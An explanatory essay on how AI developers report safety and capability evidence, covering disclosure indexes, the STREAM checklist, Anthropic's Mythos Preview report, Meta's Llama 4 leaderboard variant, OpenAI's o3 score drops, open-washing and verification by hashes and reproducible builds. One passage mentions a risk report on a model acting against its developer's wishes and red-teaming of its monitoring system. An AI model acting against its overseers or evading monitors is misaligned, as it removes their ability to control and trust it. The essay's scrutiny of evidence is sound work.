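In 2020 the ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match the usage in other sciences, so on older papers each word has the meaning the other has now. The two "Results" badges are much harder to earn than the others, because another team has to do the study again or at least rerun it. A sound paper may lack one simply because no other team was willing to do that work.

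### Do badges make readers more trusting?

Most US adults say in surveys that open data would make them trust research more. An experiment can test whether open data actually makes readers trust a particular paper more. Field and colleagues' experiment on preregistration was inconclusive.

Schneider, Rosman and colleagues had clearer results in *Do Open Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists Among Undergraduates, Scientists, and the Public?* (2022). They showed participants papers with badges for open practices, papers marked as not having earned them, and papers with no badge information. Students and scientists trusted the authors most when a paper had badges and least when it was marked as lacking them. Members of the public also trusted authors more when a paper had badges than when it was marked as lacking them, but the experiment did not show that badges raised their trust above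 the level for papers with no badge information.

This kind of experiment measures how people respond to a badge, and they could respond the same way to a badge that meant nothing. The extra trust a badge justifies depends on what someone checked before awarding it. The open-data badge at *Psychological Science* required authors to deposit their data, but nobody had to rerun the analysis. When others later tried to reproduce 25 badged papers, they could not recover some of the published numbers in ten of them.

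## What developers' model reports disclose

Readers of model reports, like readers of journal articles, often ask for "the data". In a model report, this can mean the text and images used to train the model, the questions and tasks used to test it, or the detailed test results. A developer can publish any of these without the others. Each lets an outsider check something different, and publishing each has different drawbacks.

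### Training data, test materials and raw results

An outsider who has the training data can look for train-test overlap. Suppose the training data includes the answers to 30 of 100 test questions, and the model gets all 30 right. If it can answer only 40% of new questions, it gets 28 of the other 70 right and scores 58%. On a test of dangerous knowledge, the inflated score makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Overlap can also make a model look safer on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests, because it may have learned to refuse those particular requests but not similar ones.

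Copyright is a major reason developers keep training data secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their sources, and that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. But a developer can measure how much its training data overlaps with test data and publish the figure without releasing the data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that developers had made overlap public for 9 of 30 models. They had released the training data under open licences for four and published their method and statistics for five. For the other 21, only the developer could calculate the overlap.

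Test materials include the questions, the prompts, the scoring guide and the program that runs the test. With them, an expert can judge whether the test measures a real danger, and anyone with access to the model can rerun the test. Publishing them can help attackers or spoil the test for later models.

Raw results are the model's answers, the score for each question and each run, and the graders' marks. Outsiders can use them to recalculate averages, look for scoring mistakes and see how much the results vary. Publishing the answers may be dangerous, but the scores alone are of little use to an attacker. OpenAI released the scores from its 2024 biology experiment but withheld the full set of questions.

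### The STREAM checklist

Most model reports include too little of this material for a reader to check a result, so a more modest aim is for developers to describe their tests properly. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

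| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test concerns, the scores that would establish or rule out a worrying ability, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, how the scoring guide was written, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, which safeguards were on, and how testers tried to bring out its full ability |
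| Performance | Average or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How well people did on the same test and how they were recruited, or another comparison with an explanation |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what result would have overturned it, whether that was preregistered, forecasts, time allowed for review, and notable disagreements |

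A report earns partial credit on a criterion if it includes the required minimum, and full credit if it includes all or most of the further details. When a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM assesses how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could get full marks for precisely describing a useless test, but the description would let readers recognize the test's flaws.

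### Three reports measured against STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published between April and June 2025. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report independently, and all three then settled disagreements. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

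| Item | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria at least partly met | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another | At most 11 of 23 for any test | At most 5 of 19 for any test |
| Confidence intervals on a virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Human scores on the same test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sample question from any test | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
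| Specific results that would overturn the conclusion | No | No | No |

Of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, 16 were partly met by at least one report, so each company could have improved its report by copying its competitors. No report met the other seven. The omission in the last row of the table is the most serious for a safety claim, because if a developer never says what result would have changed its mind, a reader cannot tell whether the test could have led to any other conclusion.

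Missing details can change what a result seems to mean. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the others. The comparison is imperfect because the experts answered a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

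OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to identify every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, so OpenAI was hardly concealing the difference. But few readers would have guessed that models with the same score on the easier version could differ on the harder one.

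Anthropic's report on Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no sample question. Readers therefore could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure, abilities that imply very different dangers.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so their low marks are not evidence that the companies ignored it. Reed and colleagues also chose some of the most detailed reports of their time.

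### The Transparency Index

STREAM covers one part of a report, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a company's disclosures as a whole. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have produced the index since 2023. It scores companies on 100 indicators, worth one point each, including the size of the training data and the protection of whistleblowers.

For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven companies wrote their own submissions, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The team then let the companies respond, which raised scores by an average of 9.7 points.

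Companies averaged 40.69 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so companies appear to have lost most of the gains they made in 2024.

Part of this fall comes from changes to the Index. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new in 2025 and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers deliberately made several harder to satisfy. They also added four companies with low scores. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 49, though the 2024 average included five others that were no longer in the Index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, reports that the share of contacted companies willing to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

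However, some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Such a withdrawal is better evidence of declining openness than the average, because it does not depend on how the researchers wrote the indicators.

The results on testing bear most directly on safety claims:

| What companies disclosed | Number of 13 |
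|---|---|
| Tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
| Code and prompts to repeat those tests | 2 |
| Tests of its risks, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts to repeat those tests | 1 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts to repeat those tests | 0 |
| Train-test overlap | 0 |

IBM satisfied every indicator about its model except train-test overlap and repeatable tests of safeguards, which no company satisfied. It gave an outside party access to its training data, so someone other than IBM may be able to measure the overlap. For most of the other companies, readers have no way to calculate it.

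### What the scores reward

The newest scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), tries to judge conduct as well as disclosure. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic did best with a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4). OpenAI scored 2.28, listed as a C in the grade table but a C+ in the text. Google DeepMind scored 2.01, a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

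Unlike a count of indicators, experts can give a serious omission more weight than a trivial one. But the panel relied mainly on public documents and on a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The institute acknowledges that it could not verify the companies' claims and had to assume their official reports were true. A company that described its tests dishonestly might therefore get a better grade than one that described weak tests accurately.

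The information-sharing grade also includes indicators that are weak evidence of a report's reliability. One of the ten is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could oppose the ban and still report its test results honestly.

Grades can depend on which model the assessors choose. According to the institute, no company ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model selected for the index. But in April Anthropic had published two such trials of Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners. A reader who saw only the grade might conclude that Anthropic had run none.

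The Transparency Index has a different bias, because it rewards companies for putting effort into dealing with the researchers. In some cases, the researchers give a company a point for explaining that it doesn't have the information and naming the supplier that does. Disclosure is also easier for some companies than others. IBM put the total cost of one of its models at $10 million, so it may have had fewer commercial secrets to protect than a company with a far more expensive model.

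Neither index measures whether companies with high scores make fewer false safety claims. A low score is still useful because it usually means the evidence needed to check a claim is missing.

### What Anthropic published about Mythos Preview

Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026, is a good report on a powerful model and shows how far disclosure currently goes. Anthropic decided to withhold the model from general release, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

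The biology section contains much of the information recommended in STREAM, including thresholds for each test and the number of people in each trial. In one trial, biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 kinds of critical failure, each enough to make the procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 failures notable. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The control group of six had only the internet.

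Anthropic also published results that crossed its thresholds. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks for which the company had set a threshold of 0.80. On virology questions with images, the model scored 0.574, while experts averaged 0.221. The company concluded that it was hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic training make a known weapon, and it applied safeguards against that danger.

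Anthropic says how many points the graders' scoring guide had but does not publish the guide. It also left out biology tests on which Opus 4.5 had already reached the top of the scale, and a set of computational biology tasks because of concerns about how they were specified and scored. These may be good reasons, and Anthropic says the omitted tests had played only a very limited role in earlier assessments. But readers can't check whether the omitted results would have supported the same conclusions.

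### What nobody outside could check

The weakest point concerned the threshold for automated research, which at the time meant compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into a single measure of ability and compared its recent rate of improvement with its earlier rate. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods.

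Some of these figures are well above a doubling, but Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, because human researchers had produced the gains it could identify. It based this on interviews with the people involved, which it called its most direct evidence but also the part it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were commercially or scientifically sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

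Readers could not recalculate the rate of improvement either, because most of the benchmarks were internal. Anthropic also cited a survey in which technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, and it calculated that this would less than double the overall rate of progress. The calculation depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, but the report does not give the figure Anthropic used.

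The final decision rested largely on the judgement of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. To support this, the company published examples of the model's mistakes. In one, a user caught a series of factual errors in a tutorial the model had written. Anthropic redacted several of the technical details, so specialists cannot always tell what the model got wrong.

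Anthropic deserves credit for saying that it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Readers can use this to judge how far to trust the conclusion, but not to test it.

Anthropic also corrected its work publicly. The day after publication, it removed a quotation that it had attributed to the wrong model and revised its summary of an outside organisation's findings. A more important correction appears in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion document on the danger of the model acting against its developer's wishes. On 10 April, the company clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. For three days, readers could have believed that the safeguard had passed a much broader test. They could not inspect the test themselves, so they relied on Anthropic to correct the account.

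Redaction has continued since then. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers readers to a redacted version of its August risk report.

### Late and missing reports

A thorough report is less useful if it arrives after people have started using the model. Gemini 2.5 was already Google's flagship when companies chose their models for the Transparency Index in May 2025. On 27 June, Google DeepMind published the report that Reed and colleagues examined. Customers who had adopted the model by May could not have read that report first, and outside experts had no chance by then to notice that it lacked human scores.

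Other companies published less. According to Reed and colleagues, some had released no report on their flagship models, or had said too little about biology for a useful comparison. In the Transparency Index, xAI earned no points for Grok 3 on risks or on safeguards for the model itself, and two out of five on safeguards for its later use. A year later, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute found "gaping holes" in the company's risk assessment, which used weak elicitation and had no data on AI research. The institute called Grok 4 a regression with concerning tendencies.

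xAI may have had an innocent reason for these gaps, but no explanation for a missing result supports a claim that the model is safe. An empty section is more worrying when competitors have filled it, because they have shown that a company can publish the information.

Companies' reasons for staying out of the Transparency Index were not very persuasive. One company said it was too busy. Another argued that this kind of transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell to other businesses, but the three highest scorers all do.

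### Why page count is a poor signal

Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview is about 245 pages long, and its report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200. Above some minimum, readers can learn very little from a report's length about whether its important claims are well supported. They may still take such length as a sign of care, and a company that ran no tests would struggle to fill 200 pages with real results.

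The Mythos Preview report has about 13 pages on chemical and biological tests, about 39 on the model's possible welfare, and another 20 on staff impressions and striking outputs. The last two subjects may deserve the space, but they do not help a reader decide whether the model could help a terrorist. The report gives only one paragraph to its explanation that human researchers were responsible for the model's gains, although a major safety conclusion depended on it.

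Length also fails the signalling condition, because a careless developer can pad a report as easily as a careful one, especially now that language models can write the padding. Omissions may even be harder to notice in a very long report, since fewer people will finish it. A reader with an hour would learn more by picking the most important safety claim and checking whether the report gives the model version, the number of runs, the comparison with people and the result that would have changed the conclusion.

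### The evidential inversion

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues at the University of Oxford (2026) argue that this lack of evidence is part of a pattern they call "evidential inversion". In most of machine learning, researchers expect more openness as a claim becomes more important, but the reverse is often true of safety claims about the most capable models. For example, researchers can usually rerun a standard image-recognition test, which has modest consequences, but a developer may publish only a summary to support a statement that a model falls below a danger threshold.

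They cite Mythos Preview as an example. Anthropic published a great deal about the model, and government and academic groups also assessed it, but important parts of the risk report were redacted and outsiders could not reproduce the main safety results. They consider this the most cooperative disclosure currently available, which makes the remaining gap more significant.

The Transparency Index supports part of the argument. Twelve companies published tests of ability, but only four published tests of risk at release. One of those four released the code and prompts for its risk tests, compared with two of the twelve for ability, so the published risk tests were no harder to repeat. The inversion therefore seems to lie mainly in whether companies publish risk results at all, though these numbers are very small. Companies also have more reason to publish ability tests, which help to sell a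 model, than risk tests, which may help someone sue the developer.

### Three tiers of disclosure

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a remedy for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would list every safety claim in the paper, state which version of the model they tested and under what conditions, and place each claim in one of three tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What the evidence can support |
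|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release would add little risk | Prompts, code, scoring guide and model version, so that others can rerun the test | An ordinary scientific claim |
| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | Full material for approved reviewers, and a public summary of methods and results | A strong claim with stated qualifications |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | A public explanation of why | Background only, with no claim that the model is below a threshold or fit for release |

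Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, submits a paper on its 200 hacking tasks. If it publishes the tasks and code, it can claim that its model completes fewer than 20% of the tasks, and anyone with access to the model can check. If the tasks reveal unknown flaws in real software, it can show them to a confidential panel instead. If it won't show them to anyone, it can still describe the exercise but cannot conclude that the model is below the danger threshold.

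The third tier, the most original part of the proposal, would let a company withhold evidence as long as it made a weaker claim. Companies usually explain why they can't publish something, and the explanation is often reasonable, but it doesn't make the claim any better supported.

Under the proposed tiers, Anthropic could have published its biology results for Mythos Preview with qualifications if independent reviewers had seen the full scoring guides. The company's statement that human researchers had produced the model's gains would have needed the same kind of review. Anthropic did give some outsiders extra details, but under the proposal reviewers would also have publicly stated whether the evidence was adequate.

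The proposal would start with the list of claims alone. In the second year, a panel of five to seven academics and staff from government institutes would review at most five papers. Members who had worked with a paper's authors in the previous five years would have to step aside. Such a panel could develop a method but could not keep up with the industry's releases. The rule also would not apply to company reports like the one on Mythos Preview, which never go through conference review. A regulator or a large customer would have to adopt the tiers to cover those reports.

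### Attackers and spoiled tests

The risk of helping attackers, the most common objection to disclosure, is a strong reason to withhold a list of effective prompts or the hardest steps in making a weapon, but it justifies much less secrecy than companies practise. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing how many questions a test contained, how often graders agreed or how well human experts did, so Google did not need to omit the experts' scores to protect anyone. Eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index even described how they protect their models against theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

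Publishing questions can also contaminate a test, but developers can reduce this risk by keeping most of the questions private. Mythos Preview's report includes a task that required the model to design RNA sequences for Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. Neither the sequences nor the task's goals had been published, so the model could not have learned them from public sources. Releasing one sample question from a 33-question test would put at most 3% of the score at risk, and the developer could avoid even that by replacing the question. However, when a test is private, readers have to trust someone else's account of what was in it.

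The risk of contamination also doesn't justify keeping overlap secret, because a developer can report that 12% of a test's questions appeared in its training data without publishing the questions.

### The penalty on candour

The objection that disclosure hurts honest companies is harder to answer. Suppose two developers each run ten tests and get two alarming results. One publishes all ten, and the other publishes only the eight reassuring ones. A customer who just counts alarming results will prefer the second developer, although the models are equally dangerous. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks may also expose a company to lawsuits.

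Detailed reports give critics more to examine. Reed and colleagues could criticize the human comparisons and scoring methods of three companies because those companies had described them. They could not examine companies that had published nothing. Readers who remember only the faults may therefore mistake the three companies with the best reports for the worst companies.

Scorecards can correct this by counting silence as a failure. Both indexes do so to some extent, and Anthropic received the highest grade for information sharing, a B+, in the Future of Life Institute's ranking, despite reviewers' sharp criticism of its conduct. Praise from researchers may not make up for a lost customer or a lawsuit, though. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider a related worry, that strict rules would drive companies away from scientific conferences. They reply that a company's refusal to show its evidence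 even in confidence is itself informative. That holds only if readers draw the inference, and many did not in the disclosure experiment by Jin and colleagues.

If every developer had to report results from the same list of tests, omissions would be obvious, and a company that reported all its results would no longer look worse than one that left some out. Laws that require developers to publish reports can move companies in this direction, but such laws do little for the more open company if its rivals can still choose which tests to include.

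## Released models and code that differ from what was tested

Releasing a model's weights, unlike publishing a report, lets outsiders rerun the published tests, write harder ones, look for flaws, and keep a copy that the developer cannot change later. Releasing the test code helps too, much as shared code helps analysts reproduce a scientific paper. But outsiders can't tell from the finished model how many versions the developer tried, what the training data contained, or whether that model earned the published score. In the spring of 2025, well-known models from Meta and OpenAI turned out to differ from the versions behind their headline results.

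### Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. LMArena converts millions of these votes into scores. On the usual scale, voters prefer a model with a 100-point lead about 64% of the time.

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025. Willison (2025) reproduces the launch announcement, in which Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, promoted the model's value for money "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". The public could not download that version. Its leaderboard name, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, hinted at the difference, but heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* found no notice that the results did not apply to the freely available model.

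After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the Maverick model's head-to-head contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version wrote longer, more heavily formatted replies with frequent emoji. In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. LMArena then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

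Meta replied that it experiments with many versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online called the answer somewhat evasive, but noted that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised entries. Meta had also used the word "experimental" in its announcement, so it said nothing false. Still, a developer choosing a model to build on would have learned little about the downloadable Maverick from the chat-optimised version's score of 1417.

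The released model could still be good despite its lower ranking. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, a page by a research institute that tracks AI progress, ranks it 15th of 101 models at the time of its release on an index that combines many tests. Voters may have preferred the other version's chattier style. Because Meta had released the weights, LMArena could test the public version without Meta's help, and the discrepancy became known within days.

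### Private testing of many variants

Meta had tried many more versions than the two that became public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million LMArena contests involving 243 models from 42 developers. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard. Meta tested another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images, bringing its total to 43. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

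A developer that tests many variants and publishes one score can benefit from luck. If it enters 27 identical copies of a model whose true score is 1200, and measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best copy will score about 1220 on average. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error overlapped, as LMArena stressed in its reply, but publishing only the higher score would still have gained a developer four places.

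The advantage from this kind of luck shrinks as new votes arrive, because the winning copy is no better than the others. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero after that. Singh and colleagues had suggested a much larger effect, but their paper is inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that these figures came from a simulation in which the researchers arbitrarily chose how much the variants differed. The objection is sound, so the simulation is better evidence that an advantage exists than of how large it is.

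If the variants differ in quality as voters see it, choosing the voters' favourite produces a gain that persists when new votes come in. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them, though even their margins of error overlapped slightly. LMArena considers this kind of gain good because it means the leaderboard has helped a company find its best model. That is reasonable if voters' taste is a good guide to quality and the company releases the winning version, but Meta did not release the version that scored 1417.

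The paper discloses that many of its authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies the paper criticises. LMArena says that its rules had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. An early reply from LMArena disappointed Willison because it did not address the point he found most interesting, that companies could submit dozens of models and publish only the highest score.

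In its fuller reply, LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. The new votes should remove most of the luck from the score, but readers still wouldn't see the other variants' scores. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time.

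### OpenAI's o3 and the FrontierMath test

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to test advanced models. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved over 25% of them. No other model had solved more than about 2%. Readers had reason to trust the score because an independent institute had written the problems and most of them were unpublished.

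OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to both the problems and the solutions. The exception was an unfinished set of 50 problems, whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked before announcing the test in November but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch AI did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions.

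Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch AI acknowledges that the contract did not prevent it from telling them. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and there is no evidence that it broke this promise. But outsiders had no way to check, and until January 2025 most did not know they had reason to. Fortune (2025) advised readers to scrutinise OpenAI's next release.

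OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. When Epoch AI tested the released model, it solved about 10% of the problems, a smaller share than the version tested before release. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), from another nonprofit, ARC Prize, reports a similar drop on ARC Prize's own test of visual puzzles, which are easy for people and hard for AI models.

| Test | Version shown in December 2024 | Version released in April 2025 |
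|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% |
| ARC-AGI-1, lower computing setting | 76% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-1, higher computing setting | 88% | 53% |

OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the December version, tuned for chat and products, and that customers could not buy as much computing power per question as the December version had used. OpenAI also said that it had trained the December version on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. According to Candid.Technology, OpenAI employee Wenda Zhou explained that the company had made the model cheaper to run and more useful in general.

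The FrontierMath figures also come from different sets of problems. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, therefore advised readers to look into version numbers rather than stop trusting benchmarks. BusinessGhana reports that when Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced the higher score, he said it came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". The company's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's later figure. But the higher score received most of the attention, and people who bought access to o3 could not reproduce it.

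The test's secrecy also kept most outsiders from finding its errors. Only twelve problems are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced corrections after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Scores rose for all models, although their ranking stayed similar. By then the test was no longer too hard for the best models, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set.

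### What carries over to safety claims

Meta and OpenAI were making claims about ability, not safety. A company needs high scores to impress customers, but a low score to show that its model can't help with a cyberattack. Testing a stronger model than the one released can therefore mislead customers about ability but be harmless when the claim is about safety. If OpenAI had tested the more powerful December version of o3 for dangerous abilities and found none, the result would have been reassuring about the weaker model it released. A safety test would be dangerously misleading if the company tested a weaker version and released a stronger one.

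This could happen without any intent to deceive. Larkfield, the imaginary developer, might find that its model completes 13% of its hacking tasks, then train the model to use software tools more reliably because customers asked for it. If tested, the new version might complete 24%, above the 20% threshold. The published 13% would then be accurate only for the earlier version, which nobody uses.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can add filters that block dangerous requests, but someone who downloads the weights can leave the filters out. A test of the filtered service is therefore no evidence that the downloadable model is safe. The company can also weaken the filters later without changing the weights or the model's name.

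Private variants and early access to test questions can also make safety claims misleading. A developer could test several variants and report only the one that gave the fewest harmful answers, or train its model to refuse the specific requests in the test.

### Open-washing

"Open-washing" is critics' term for marketing a system as open while withholding parts that outsiders need to examine or reuse it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) cites scholars who warn that companies do this to influence policymakers, regulators and customers. It also notes that people often call a model open source when its developer has released only the weights, which are not enough for outsiders to fully understand or reproduce it.

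Meta called the downloadable Maverick its "open source version", whereas Singh and colleagues class Meta's models as open-weight. The definition used can change estimates substantially. Singh and colleagues estimated that fully open-source models had received 8.9% of LMArena's data. LMArena objected that they had left out open-weight models such as Llama, and that the right figure for open models was 40.9%. Singh and colleagues had counted open-weight models separately, at 29.7%, so most of the disagreement was about what "open" means.

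Many models called open are only partly open. Based on their licences, Singh and colleagues classed 83 models on LMArena as open-weight and only 41 as fully open source. It is harder to show that companies use the word "open" to mislead, since they may have legal or commercial reasons to withhold their data and may sincerely consider downloadable weights open. Greater openness is possible, as the Allen Institute for AI has released powerful models that are fully open source.

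A reader can avoid the argument over the label by asking how open each part is. *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023) assessed alternatives to ChatGPT this way, covering their data, models, documentation and means of access. A reader judging a safety claim needs to know whether the developer released the parts required to check it. With the weights alone, a reader can test whether a model gives dangerous answers, but can't find out whether the test questions were in its training data.

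### SpaceXAI's recommendation code

Publishing complete code does not show which program a company actually runs. The social network X has published the code that chooses posts for its "For You" feed several times. In January 2026, PPC Land (2026) reported that Elon Musk had promised a new release every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes Musk calling the release a victory for transparency, but the researchers it interviewed said the release would not help anyone trying to understand how X works. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes that the release appeared to lack the numbers that determine how much each factor counts, and that X probably used a specialised model instead of the published one.

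In August X published a codebase 10 to 15 times larger. According to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, it included the missing numbers and the filters that remove posts, and outsiders could run some of the ranking systems. This answered part of the earlier criticism, but several Slashdot readers asked how anyone could know that X ran the same code on its own computers. One expected the published code to be mostly genuine but to lack the "levers" that staff could pull on the live system.

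Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, had invited Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, to help with the release. Tang (2026) writes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that publishing the weights of the running system could have helped fraudsters and "would not even pin which system was released". An outsider with the weights would not know that X used them to choose anyone's posts. Tang sees the same problem in AI models generally. A company can replace "Model 4.5" with a different model under the same name, and neither its customers nor readers of its safety report can tell.

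In July Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matched the published code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a check would be more informative than publishing more code, but it would cover only the period of the review, and X could change the system the next day. Knowing which program is running at any given time requires a technical method.

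### Published hashes

The simplest way to show that a released model is the one that was tested is to publish a hash of the tested model's weights. The hash identifies the weight file, just as a hash can seal a test plan. If LMArena had listed the hash of the weights behind each score, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have computed its hash and seen on the first day that it was not the model that scored 1417.

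Matching hashes prove that two files are identical, but different hashes don't show how much the files differ. If the developer compresses a model to run faster, its hash will no longer match the original's, even if the model behaves almost the same. The developer also needs to hash the system prompt, the filters and the settings, since changing any of these can change the model's answers.

A matching hash also doesn't prove that the developer tested the file. Larkfield could test one model and print another's hash in its report. Customers who use the model over the internet never receive a file to hash. To address this, Tang proposes making the hash part of the model's name and running the model so that the same input always gives the same output. Someone who later obtained the weights could then replay old questions and check that the answers match.

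### Reproducible builds

Most programs reach users as binaries, which are files of machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. Educated Guesswork asks why users should believe that the binary came from the source code reviewers examined. Hashes alone can't show that it did, because compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different files. For instance, the compiler may include the time or a folder name.

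A reproducible build removes these differences, so the same source code always produces exactly the same binary. An outsider can then compile the published code and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the program the company distributes. If the hashes match, the program came from that code. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that one honest person who rebuilds the program and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

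However, a third party has to verify the builds. The programmer behind agwa.name argues for this and runs a service that does it for Google's programming language Go. A matching build shows that reviewers examined the right code, but not that the code is safe.

Reproducible builds work better for the software around a model than for the model itself. To rebuild the weights, an outsider would need the training data and enormous computing power, and small differences in the order of calculations could still change the result. Reproducible builds also can't prove what a company runs on its own computers. X, for example, could publish code that compiles but run something else.

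### Certified tests in secure hardware

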